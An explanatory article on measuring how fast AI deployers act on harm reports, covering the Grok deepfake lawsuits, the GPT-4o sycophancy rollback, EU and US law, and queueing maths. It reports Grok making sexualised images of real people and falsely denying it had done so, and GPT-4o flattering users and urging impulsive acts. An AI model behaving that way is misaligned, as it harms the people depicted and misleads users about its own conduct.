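# Response times to incident reports as a safety measure for AI deployers

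## What time-to-action measures

Time-to-action is the time between an organisation receiving a report of harm and making the decision or change that closes it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the organisation is a deployer, meaning a company or public body that runs an AI system for others to use, including a developer that operates its own chatbot. A report is any message from a user or an outsider about harmful content, harmful behaviour by the system, or a flaw in it. Online platforms in the European Union already publish a similar figure for illegal content. People disagree about whether AI deployers should publish one for everything reported to them and let outsiders audit it as a standard measure of accountability. The question is hard to settle partly because people use the same name for several different delays.

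### One report from beginning to end

Jane Doe, a woman in South Carolina, alleges in her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that she posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on the social network X on 2 January 2026. By the next morning Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, had used it to make a picture of her in a revealing bikini and posted that publicly at another user's request. She reported the picture almost at once, but X refused to take it down. She kept reporting it several times a day, and X removed it on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. Her account remains an allegation. xAI has asked the judge to pause the case and wants to move it to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026).

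Her case follows stages that most reports share. Harm begins when the picture is posted, and then someone notices it. The company receives a report, sorts it by type and urgency, and passes it to a reviewer, who may be a person or a program. The reviewer decides, the company carries out the decision, and someone tells the person who complained. Software can complete several of these stages in a second. Other stages may never happen. For example, Doe mentions no message from X telling her that the picture had been removed.

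Each pair of stages gives a different delay:

| From | To | In Doe's account | What the delay shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture goes up | Doe sees it | Overnight | How long harm runs before anyone can complain |
| First report | X's first refusal | No time given | How fast the company decides |
| First report | Removal | Two to three days | How long the picture stayed up once the company had word of it |
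| Picture goes up | Removal | Three days | How long other people could see it |
| First report | xAI announces a block on such edits | 11 days | How long the product could still do the same to someone else |

Write *h* for the moment harm begins, *n* for the moment someone notices, *r* for receipt of the report and *a* for the action. Then

*a* − *h* = (*n* − *h*) + (*r* − *n*) + (*a* − *r*).

The left-hand side is the victim's whole exposure, and time-to-action is only the last bracket. A company can cut time-to-action to minutes and still leave a picture up for months if nobody comes across it or can find the reporting form. One of the four people now suing xAI is not alleged to use X. As KQED reported, she alleges that her father used Grok to alter images of her as a minor, and she learned of his arrest on 26 February. The images never appeared on X. Harm of this kind can occur without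 anyone ever reporting it to the deployer, in which case no time-to-action figure includes it.

Time-to-action also depends on whether it is measured for each report or for each piece of content. Doe sent many reports about one picture. If X had refused her first report within an hour and granted her last within an hour, measuring each report separately would give at most an hour for each, while measuring from her first report until X granted one would give two days or more.

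A refusal closes a report just as a removal does, and it should count as an action because some reports are mistaken and a refusal with reasons is the right answer to them. But the time-to-action figure then doesn't show whether the refusal was correct. Nisha, a woman whose story appears in BOOM's *Put Her in a Bikini*, reported an image to X and was told a day later that it broke no rule. Her report had a time-to-action of one day, though the image stayed up. According to the Associated Press, Ashley St. Clair, who has also sued xAI, said X first replied that the images of her violated no policy and then promised not to let anyone alter her image without her consent. It is not obvious which reply ended the report.

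Time to first response is a separate measure and much easier to keep low. It runs from receipt to the first reply of any kind, including automatic replies. Doe complained to Grok through the interface X provides, and the reply contained a denial that Grok had made the picture, a claim that it could not make pictures, and an apology. Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, cautions that such replies from a chatbot are inherently unreliable. A deployer that counted them could still publish a first-response time of seconds. A Reuters reporter who asked X about the images also got an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies", according to The Gleaner (2026).

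The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online intermediaries, platforms and search engines, requires companies to publish transparency reports with totals and summary times for their moderation work. For orders from national authorities, the template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has separate columns for the median time to confirm receipt and the median time to give effect to the order. For notices, the DSA's term for reports of allegedly illegal content, it has only a "median time to take action". Automattic, the company behind the blogging site Tumblr, described its own figure for the first half of 2025 as the median time to "respond to these notices and/or take action", so readers can't tell whether it measures replies or removals.

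### What counts as action

Deleting a picture is about the simplest action a deployer can take, and many reports to AI deployers call for something else. When a user reports that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, there is often nothing to delete, because the advice is in one private conversation, and the remedy is to change the model or the filters around it. If someone reports a customer who uses the system for fraud, the deployer can restrict or ban the account. A researcher's report of a way to steal data through the product calls for a repair. If a message shows that somebody is about to kill themselves or another person, the action is to call the police or an ambulance, and a response time measured in days is useless.

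The order of the stages can also change. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish an issue, which is a condition in the system that could lead to harm, from an incident, which is an event that caused harm or could have. Someone may report an issue before any harm has begun, in which case there is no exposure time to measure. Wei and Heim also distinguish safety (protecting people from the system) from security (protecting the system from people). Publishing details of a security flaw carries its own risks, so a deployer can have good reason to fix the flaw before disclosing it.

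One complaint may also need several actions. When X announced its restrictions on 14 January, its safety team listed removal of content, measures against users who broke the rules, reports to law enforcement and a technical block on editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to ForkLog's *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok* (2026). These actions may finish on different days, so somebody has to decide which one marks the end of the response time.

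A change to the model is the hardest action to time. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they had concluded that the behaviour was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

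So the delay from decision to fix was some hours if the new prompt counts as a fix, and between one and two days if only the full return to the old model does. The starting point is also unclear, because OpenAI was responding to accumulated feedback and internal signals rather than a single report. The 24 hours were partly a precaution, since changing a model too hastily can introduce a fault for everyone who uses it, whereas deleting a post too hastily wrongs its author and its readers.

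A model fix may also be partial in ways that a deletion is not. On 8 January xAI limited Grok's image features on X to paying subscribers. Doe's lawyers cite researchers' estimate that Grok was still producing 1,500 sexualised deepfakes an hour the next day. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes X's statement that the block of 14 January applied to all users, including paying ones. But the Associated Press said the ban covered places where such images are illegal, DW reported that X was blocking some image generation by location, and Doe's lawyers say the new policy did nothing to stop the practice across the United States. Whether xAI had fixed the problem by mid-January therefore depended on where a person lived.

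A fix also doesn't remove images that have already been made. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the images were still on Grok's own website months after the pledge and disappeared shortly after journalists asked about them. Conversely, Doe's lawyers argue that after her picture was deleted, nothing prevented Grok from making another.

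*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early catalogue of what a developer can do after releasing a model. It focuses on catastrophic risks, on the scale of several million deaths, but most of its options also suit smaller harms. A developer can block particular users, limit how often anyone may call the model, remove or filter a capability, forbid a use, or shut the model down. The paper builds a four-part process around these options, borrowed from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. User reports enter at the monitoring stage, alongside press stories, incident databases and flaws that outside researchers find. Staff then separate real incidents from authorised tests and false alarms, and escalate what they cannot settle themselves.

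O'Brien and colleagues limited the scheme to models that people reach through an interface the developer controls, because a developer cannot recall copies of a model that others have downloaded. They gave two examples of shutdown. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Neither product had been out long enough for other businesses to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as dependence grew, because a shutdown would then break their customers' products and, in some industries, lead to deaths. A slow correction may come from neglect or from care for those customers, and an outsider cannot tell which from the delay alone.

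### Who reports, and why it matters after release

Doe was both a user and a victim, but many victims are not users, and the people who report on their behalf may be relatives, journalists or researchers. The DSA also provides for trusted flaggers, which are bodies with expertise in particular kinds of illegal content. EU member states approve them, and platforms must give their notices priority. The Commission's template has a separate median for these notices, which is sensible because an expert's notice may need less checking than a stranger's. AI companies vary more in whose reports they accept. Wei and Heim found that not all model developers have a channel for users or the public to report harm, and that existing forms do not always capture what happened. Without a channel, there is no moment of receipt from which to measure time-to-action.

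Reports after release matter because testing beforehand misses problems. OpenAI's evaluations of the sycophantic update and its trial with a small group of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Ordinary people then complained about it on social media.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) starts from that episode. It proposes that people affected by a specific system report particular experiences, that an administrator pool the reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and that certain findings trigger action, such as a return to an earlier model. The administrator might be the company, an organisation that uses the product (a hospital, say), or an outside body such as a regulator or a charity.

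The scheme differs from a complaints desk because it pools reports. Dai and colleagues contrast two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint to the bank concerned and requires the bank to answer, so it focuses on settling individual complaints. Analysts using the vaccine reporting system VAERS treat a single report as weak evidence and look for side effects that are reported more often than expected. Their analysis helped show that younger men were the group at raised risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination.

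Response times are harder to measure when a problem shows up only as a pattern across reports. If the pattern becomes visible only after *k* reports, and they arrive at *λ* a day, then on average *k*/*λ* days pass before anybody could see it. With 40 reports needed and five arriving a day, that is eight days, however promptly staff close each report. A deployer could answer every message within an hour and never notice that all of them described the same fault. Timing the response to a pattern would require recording when the evidence became sufficient, which is a matter of judgement.

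Dai and colleagues acknowledge that reports are flawed data. Some are noise, organised groups can flood the system, and many people who are harmed never report it. Sycophancy was also unusually easy to joke about and share. Reddit threads from around the same time described severe mental health crises that appeared to involve ChatGPT, some of them already weeks old, but no comparable public correction followed. Dai and colleagues think this problem was probably harder to fix, and that Reddit did less than Twitter to show how widespread it was. They also warn that a company running its own reporting system may choose not to act on the findings or disclose them.

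### The answers in dispute

The company holds the records of when reports came in and what it did about them. Without disclosure, someone in Doe's position can only track how long the company takes to act on her own picture. Publishing an audited time-to-action figure would let regulators and customers compare deployers on something that matters to the people harmed, and the EU's template shows that a legislator can ask for it.

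One concern is that time-to-action may reward the wrong behavior. Wrongly refusing a report ends the measured time just as removing the content does, and a company that focuses on the figure may find ways to improve it without improving safety. Doe's lawyers mainly emphasize the safeguards that would have kept Grok from making the picture. On that view, response time is secondary, and a good score could distract from a product that should not have been released as it was.

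Wei and Heim argue that reporting systems can serve learning or accountability, but few do both well, because people who fear a penalty stop volunteering information. This applies most directly to companies and employees reporting on themselves, and less to a victim who wants a picture taken down. But a deployer under pressure to shorten its response times might improve its figures by making its reporting form harder to find.

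A middle position is that companies should publish response times separately for each kind of report and each kind of action, along with the share of reports refused and the number still open. Critics can reply that so many figures would defeat the purpose of a standard measure. They can also argue that for reports about model behaviour, neither the start nor the end of the delay is clear, so even a careful definition may not yield numbers that two companies could compare.

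## What the law already puts a time limit on

A company that learns its product has done harm may have a legal duty to answer the person who reported the harm, and may have a separate duty to notify a public authority. Only the duty to answer limits time-to-action, though people often treat the two as one. Jane Doe, for example, wanted X to take down a picture, and X could have promptly notified a regulator while leaving the picture up.

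The EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) governs responses to people who file reports. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) does too, but only for intimate images published without consent. Most of the rules legislators have written specifically for AI cover notification instead. They include the EU's AI Act, a voluntary EU code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI models, and two state laws on the most capable models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

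| Rule | Answer owed to | Trigger | Deadline | Who must act | Penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 16 | Reporter | Notice of allegedly illegal content | "Timely" | Hosting services | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | February 2024 |
| DSA, Article 22 | Trusted flagger | Notice within the flagger's field | Priority, "without undue delay" | Online platforms, except small ones | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | February 2024 |
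| DSA, Article 20 | Reporter or author | Complaint about a decision | "Timely" | Online platforms, except small ones | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | February 2024 |
| Take It Down Act | Person in the image | Valid removal request | 48 hours | Platforms for user-generated content | Federal civil penalties | 19 May 2026 |
| DSA, Article 18 | Police or courts | Suspected crime that threatens life or safety | "Promptly" | Hosting services | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | February 2024 |
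| AI Act, Article 73 | Authority | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | Providers of high-risk systems | Fines | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 in practice |
| EU code of practice | Authority | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | Companies that signed | None of its own | August 2025 |
| SB 53 | Authority | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Developers of frontier models | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
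| RAISE Act | Authority | Safety incident | 72 hours | Large developers of frontier models | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | January 2027 |

### Answering the person who reported

The DSA's best-known word on speed, "expeditiously", appears in Article 6, which concerns liability. A service that stores information at its users' request isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it keeps that protection only if it acts expeditiously to remove the content or block access to it. The DSA doesn't define this in hours, and Article 6 doesn't itself order anyone to remove content. A company that acts too slowly loses a defence, but someone still has to sue it under another law and win before it is held liable.

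Deciding when a company "knows" also takes judgement. Under Article 16, a notice gives a company knowledge only if a diligent company could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content was illegal. A notice about a video of child abuse would normally meet that test at once, but a notice alleging defamation might never meet it, because someone first has to find out whether the statement is true.

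Article 16 also creates duties that don't depend on a lawsuit. A hosting service must offer an easy way to send notices electronically. It must confirm receipt without undue delay, tell the sender what it decided, and explain how to contest the decision. It must decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". All four requirements apply, so a company that refused every notice within a minute would still break the article.

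Article 22 of the DSA requires platforms to give trusted flaggers' notices priority and decide on them without undue delay, but only when the notices fall within the flagger's own field. A platform that receives many imprecise or inaccurate notices from a flagger must tell the national authority that approved the flagger, and the authority can suspend the flagger while it investigates. Under Article 23, if someone often sends manifestly unfounded notices, platforms must warn them and then stop processing their notices for a time.

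Article 20 covers what happens after a decision. People whose notice the platform refused or whose post it removed have at least six months to complain, free of charge, through its internal system. The platform must handle complaints in a timely way and reverse wrong decisions without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise its decisions on complaints, which it may not leave to software alone. If the complaint fails, the person can go to an independent dispute body, which has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases. The DSA sets no such fixed deadline for the platform to handle complaints, and the dispute body's decision doesn't bind the platform.

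The vague wording is reasonable because a limit long enough for a difficult defamation case would be far too long for an intimate picture, while one short enough for the picture would push companies to delete disputed speech without examining it. Germany's earlier law on social networks, NetzDG, set fixed times anyway. Vague wording does make things harder for the person who reported. After three days she can't tell whether the company is late, and the company can't be sure either until a regulator or court decides.

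The Take It Down Act requires a platform that receives a valid request to remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at most. The request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that she didn't consent to its publication, and contact details. The 48 hours start when the platform receives a complete request, which may be later than the first message. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. That helps when people repost a photograph, but much less when a generator can make a slightly different picture in seconds.

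Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, and the removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it. Anyone still waiting for a removal after 48 hours can report the platform on a government website (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

Doe's reports to X came four months too early for this law to apply, and it might not have helped her anyway. The Act uses an earlier federal statute's definition of an intimate image, which covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct but probably not a picture of a woman in a revealing bikini. The DSA covers far more, because it applies to anything illegal under EU law or under any member state law that complies with EU law.

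The 48-hour limit also encourages cautious companies to delete images when in doubt. A platform that wrongly keeps an image up risks FTC enforcement, but it is protected from lawsuits if it removes an image in good faith, on facts that make unlawful publication apparent, even if the image later proves lawful. That incentive is probably acceptable for intimate images, since wrongly deleting one does the public little harm. The same rule would be much harder to defend for political speech or consumer reviews.

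Neither law is a complete accountability measure, because neither lets outsiders check whether a platform responds within a legal time limit. In Europe, the DSA requires hosting services to publish their median time to act on notices at least once a year, with an exemption for small companies, but it sets no limit in hours. The Take It Down Act in the United States does set a limit in hours, but platforms don't have to publish how long they take.

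China has rules that apply directly to what a model produces. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, Article 14 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI requires providers to promptly remove unlawful generated content, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the incident to the authorities. Article 15 requires them to publish time limits for answering complaints, so users can hold a company to a deadline, though the company sets it. Unlawful content in China includes a good deal of political speech, so responding quickly there may also mean censoring it quickly.

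### Notifying an authority

The AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer" differently from ordinary usage. In the text set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority for non-personal purposes. OpenAI is therefore the provider of ChatGPT, and a hospital whose staff use it is a deployer.

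Article 73 obliges providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. High-risk systems include those for hiring, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services, along with AI inside certain regulated products. A serious incident is one in which a system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
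- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

According to the training company AI CERTs, providers must report a widespread infringement or damage to critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware of it, a death within ten days, and other serious outcomes within fifteen. A death presumably allows more time than a power failure because investigators need to learn whether the system contributed to the death, while a power failure may still be spreading.

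In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which changed who receives some serious-incident reports but kept the deadlines the same. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, is now the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large platforms and search engines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that providers of these systems send their serious-incident reports to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the provider's country.

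The other change is that the omnibus postponed the sections that decide which systems are high-risk. Article 73 came into force on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems. The postponed sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 73 therefore seems to bind nobody until the first of those dates, though the text doesn't say so explicitly.

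The scheme does put a time limit on answering one kind of message. A deployer that discovers a serious incident has to tell the provider. If it can't reach the provider, the deployer has to notify the authority instead, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* counts 24 hours without an answer as failure to reach it. That gives a provider some reason to answer a deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, within a day. No equivalent limit applies when a patient or a job applicant writes to the same provider.

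The EU code of practice applies to the models underneath AI products rather than to high-risk uses. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Because the code requires more than an initial report, authorities can work out how long the company took to fix the problem, though the public can't.

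Signatories must also give users and other outsiders a clear channel for reporting incidents. This partly addresses Wei and Heim's finding that some developers have no such channel. The summary includes no deadline for the company to reply to people who use it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Critical safety incidents are extreme events, such as injuries resulting from loss of control over a model. Members of the public can also report to the emergency services office, but their reports don't set a deadline for the company. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a shorter ordinary deadline of 72 hours. Neither law would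 normally cover a fake nude or bad medical advice given to one user.

Signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a November 2026 declaration, promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but the declaration sets no deadline for sending them. Sending an alert after six months would be slow but would not break the promise.

All these notification periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident. User reports are one of the main ways a company learns that something has gone wrong, so a backlog of unread reports can delay both its awareness and its notification. Regulators who want timely notifications therefore have a reason to care how fast companies process user reports.

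### How far the DSA reaches into ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated this way (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT had reported 159 million for the six months to March 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

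The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet additional duties under the DSA. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that takes queries on any subject, can in principle search the whole web, and may return results in any format. Because ChatGPT can search the web, the Commission calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Under the additional duties, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, elections and fundamental rights, among other things. It must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Article 42 requires it to publish transparency reports every six months instead of every year, with the first due within two months of the new duties taking effect.

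The provisions on answering reporters mostly apply to services other than search engines. Article 16 binds hosting services, and Articles 20 and 22 bind online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public. In transparency reports, every intermediary service, including search engines, must give its median time to carry out orders from authorities and to decide complaints made under its own terms. Only hosting services must also give their median time to act on notices, which is the figure closest to time-to-action. As a search engine, ChatGPT does not have to publish it.

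Article 35 may still affect response times indirectly. It lists faster and better processing of notices among the ways a very large service can reduce the risks it has identified. If OpenAI found in its risk assessment that slow handling of reports contributed to harm, an auditor could ask what the company had done about it. That depends on OpenAI identifying the problem, or on the Commission pressing it to.

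The DSA fits private chats badly because its drafters had in mind services that store and pass on what other people provide, such as a social network that hosts a user's picture. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, OpenAI's own model writes the answer, and the DSA's definition of content moderation covers only information that users provide. A notice under Article 16 must also show exactly where the illegal item is, normally with a web address. An answer in a private conversation has no address that an outsider could give, and usually no outsider knows it exists.

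A chatbot service arguably does something like storing conversations at the user's request, since she supplies the prompt and the service keeps the conversation so that she can return to it. This argument is stronger for her own words than for the model's reply. It is strongest when she publishes the result, for example by sharing a public link to the conversation, because other people can then find it and report it. On X, Grok's pictures appear as public posts, so a person in the EU can send X a notice about one. If a different chatbot makes the same picture in a private conversation, the person shown in it may have nothing to cite in a notice.

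The designation hasn't settled how far the Commission's supervision extends. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159 million figure counts only users of the search function, who are only some of ChatGPT's users in the EU. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messaging. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission agrees, OpenAI will have to consider harm in private chats, but it still won't have a deadline for answering a user's report about a chat.

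### Reports with no legal clock

Suppose a woman in Lyon tells OpenAI that ChatGPT gave her son dangerous advice about a medicine. The company has no public content to remove, and the advice may not have been illegal. A general-purpose chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system, so Article 73 wouldn't apply even after 2027. If her son died and the model played a part, a company that had signed the code of practice would have to notify the AI Office within days, but it would still have no deadline for answering her.

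The law also sets no deadline for responding to reports of harmful behaviour that breaks no law. GPT-4o's sycophancy made the product worse and perhaps dangerous for some people, but a complaint about flattery isn't a notice of illegal content. When a user reports that a chatbot has broken the company's own rules, the only deadline is whatever the company has promised.

The law sets no deadline for acting on intimate images until somebody publishes them. The Take It Down Act applies to images on a covered platform, which the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) describes as one that serves the public and primarily provides a forum for user-generated content. A stand-alone image generator may not qualify. The girl whose father allegedly used Grok to alter pictures of her could not have used the Act's 48-hour removal deadline with X, because the pictures never appeared there. The omnibus bans AI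 systems that produce sexual deepfakes without consent. For providers, the ban applies when that is the system's purpose, or when such output is foreseeable and reproducible and they lack reasonable safeguards. The ban could lead to better products, but it doesn't set a deadline for companies to reply to victims who write to them.

Security researchers also have few legal deadlines to rely on. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to Slaughter and May (2026). If a researcher finds a way to steal data through a chatbot before any attacker does, that discovery does not trigger the deadline for notification.

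If a national authority finds that an AI system presents a risk and breaks the AI Act, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The company normally has at most 15 working days to do so, but that period begins only after the authority has investigated and reached its finding. Anyone may complain to the authority under Article 85, but the article sets no deadline for looking into the complaint.

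## How queues produce delay and what an average hides

How long a report waits depends mostly on how many reports arrive, how many the staff can close in a day, and which ones they take first. A company can truthfully publish a fast typical response time even while many people wait weeks for a response.

### Counting the open reports

Suppose a deployer receives 500 reports a day and has a steady backlog of 2,000 unresolved reports. Together, the reports in the backlog accumulate 2,000 days of waiting each day. Dividing that by the 500 reports that arrive each day gives an average wait of four days per report.

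The general rule comes from counting the same waiting twice. Over a period of *T* days with *L* reports open on average, the total waiting is *L* × *T*. If *N* reports pass through in that period and each waits *W* days on average, the total is also *N* × *W*. Setting the two equal and dividing by *T* gives

*L* = *λW*,

where *λ* is *N*/*T*, the number of reports arriving per day. This is Little's law, after John Little, who published a proof in 1961. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives a simple reason why it works: a person standing in a queue adds one to the count and is also accumulating minutes of waiting.

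The law holds no matter how irregularly reports arrive or in what order staff handle them. It also holds separately for each class of report, such as intimate images. It is therefore a useful check on a company's claims. A company that receives 500 reports a day and claims an average of twelve hours should have about 250 open. If it has 2,000, the claim may still be true of the reports it has closed, but most of the open ones can't be getting handled that quickly. Little quotes Bill Lovejoy, a researcher who often received hospital spreadsheets that did not add up and used the law as a "reality check". An auditor could check a deployer's figures the same way.

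The check can understate the average wait when reports are open at the start or end of the reporting period. Little's version for a fixed period counts reports that were already open at the start, but only the time they waited within the period. In a 30-day month with 2,000 reports open at any time, 60,000 days of waiting are spread over 17,000 reports, or about 3.5 days each. The full average is four days, because it includes the time some reports waited before the month began and others waited after it ended.

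### Running close to capacity

A deployer that can close 550 reports a day can still fall behind when it receives an average of 500, because reports arrive in bursts and some take much longer to decide than others. When the queue is empty, staff can't save their unused time for the next burst.

The simplest model treats the whole team as a single server that takes reports one at a time and can close *μ* of them a day. A new report finds *L* others in the system on average. The team needs 1/*μ* of a day for each of those and for the new report itself, so *W* = (*L* + 1)/*μ*. Replacing *L* with *λW* and solving for *W* gives

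*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*).

The average delay therefore depends on the gap between capacity and arrivals. With a capacity of 550 reports a day, the formula gives:

| Reports arriving per day | Share of time the team is busy | Average delay | Average number open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 91% | 29 minutes | 10 |
| 540 | 98% | 2.4 hours | 54 |
| 545 | 99% | 4.8 hours | 109 |
| 549 | 99.8% | 24 hours | 549 |

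An 8% rise in arrivals, from 500 to 540, makes the average delay five times longer. If arrivals reach 550 or more, the backlog grows without limit, so there is no stable average.

The formula assumes that reports arrive independently at random moments, and that the time a reviewer has already spent on a report doesn't help predict the time still needed. Real queues don't fit either assumption exactly. The delay also depends on the number of reviewers. If ten people can each close up to 55 reports a day, a report takes about 26 minutes of work, and the average delay is about 46 minutes at 500 arrivals a day and 2.7 hours at 540. The delay still rises steeply as spare capacity runs out.

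Short delays therefore require a company to pay for staff who are sometimes idle. Mark Harris, a doctor who designs staffing systems for hospital emergency departments, suggests 10% to 20% more staff than the bare minimum, according to Little. By that rule, a deployer receiving 500 reports a day would have capacity for 550 to 600. A deployer that cuts this margin to save money may see little change for months and then miss its targets badly after a small rise in reports.

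The extra staff also have to work at the stage that causes the delay. Harris found that when an emergency department has too few nurses, adding doctors doesn't help, because patients wait for the nurses while the doctors stand idle. An AI deployer could make the same mistake by hiring people to sort reports when the reports are waiting for the few engineers who can change the model.

### What a surge leaves behind

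Now suppose reports double to 1,000 a day for three days. Such a surge is most likely when a product has just gone wrong, as Grok did in January 2026, because the same fault harms many people at once. The deployer can still close only 550 reports a day, so it falls behind by 450 a day and ends the surge with 1,350 extra reports. When arrivals return to 500 a day, it can clear only 50 of the extra reports a day, so clearing them all takes 27 days.

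Over those 30 days the average delay is about 29 hours, compared with 29 minutes in an ordinary month, even though staff work just as fast as before. If the deployer had been able to close 600 reports a day, the surge would have left 1,200 extra reports, which staff would have cleared in 12 days. That 9% increase in capacity would have cut the recovery time by more than half because it would have doubled the spare capacity.

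After a deployer fixes its product, it still has to work through the reports already in the queue. *Service Health Engineering for Distributed Systems* (2026), which concerns outages in business software, counts the age of the backlog and the time needed to clear it as part of the effect on customers, even after the failed service is working again. Likewise, a deployer could block a harmful image feature within hours and still take weeks to deal with the pictures people had already reported.

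Long queues can also create more work. Little describes a load test in which keeping track of waiting requests slowed a computer server down, which made the queue longer still. The server began to fail once requests passed about 18 a second. Reports to a deployer can build up in a similar way when people who are still waiting complain again, as Jane Doe did several times a day. If 1,350 people are waiting and one in 25 of them sends another report each day, that adds 54 reports a day, more than the 50 extra that staff could handle. Recognising duplicates quickly may then shorten the wait more than hiring another reviewer would.

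### Who waits when severe reports go first

A deployer should handle a threat to someone's life before a complaint about spam. Suppose a team receives 500 reports a day, 100 of them severe, and can close 550. If the team always takes a severe report next when one is waiting, severe reports take just under six minutes on average in the single-server model, and the others take 35 minutes. The average for all reports is still 29 minutes, because the team is doing the same amount of work in a different order.

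If 40 more ordinary reports arrive each day, severe reports still take just under six minutes, but ordinary reports now take 2.9 hours and absorb nearly all of the extra delay. In the three-day surge, if one report in five were severe, staff could handle every severe report as it came in, and all 1,350 reports left over would be ordinary. So a company could publish an excellent time for severe reports while neglecting ordinary ones, or a good overall time while neglecting severe reports, if those were few.

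The order of work can also change the overall average delay when some reports take longer to review than others. If a one-minute report and a one-hour report arrive together, handling the short one first gives delays of 1 and 61 minutes, an average of 31. Handling the long one first gives delays of 60 and 61 minutes, an average of 60.5 for the same work. A company that wants a low average therefore has a reason to leave difficult reports until last, even though they may well be the serious ones.

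Large platforms rank reports more finely than "severe" and "ordinary". In *QUEST*, Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues (2021) used queueing theory and simulation to study how Facebook should run its human review of posts. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes the resulting scheme. Each post joins a queue based on its attributes and is ranked there by how severe the violation is likely to be, how many views the post will probably get, and how long the review will take. When a reviewer becomes free, the system chooses a queue that suits their skills, such as the languages they read, and gives them the top item. A report in a language that few reviewers read can therefore wait even when its queue is short, because none of those reviewers is free.

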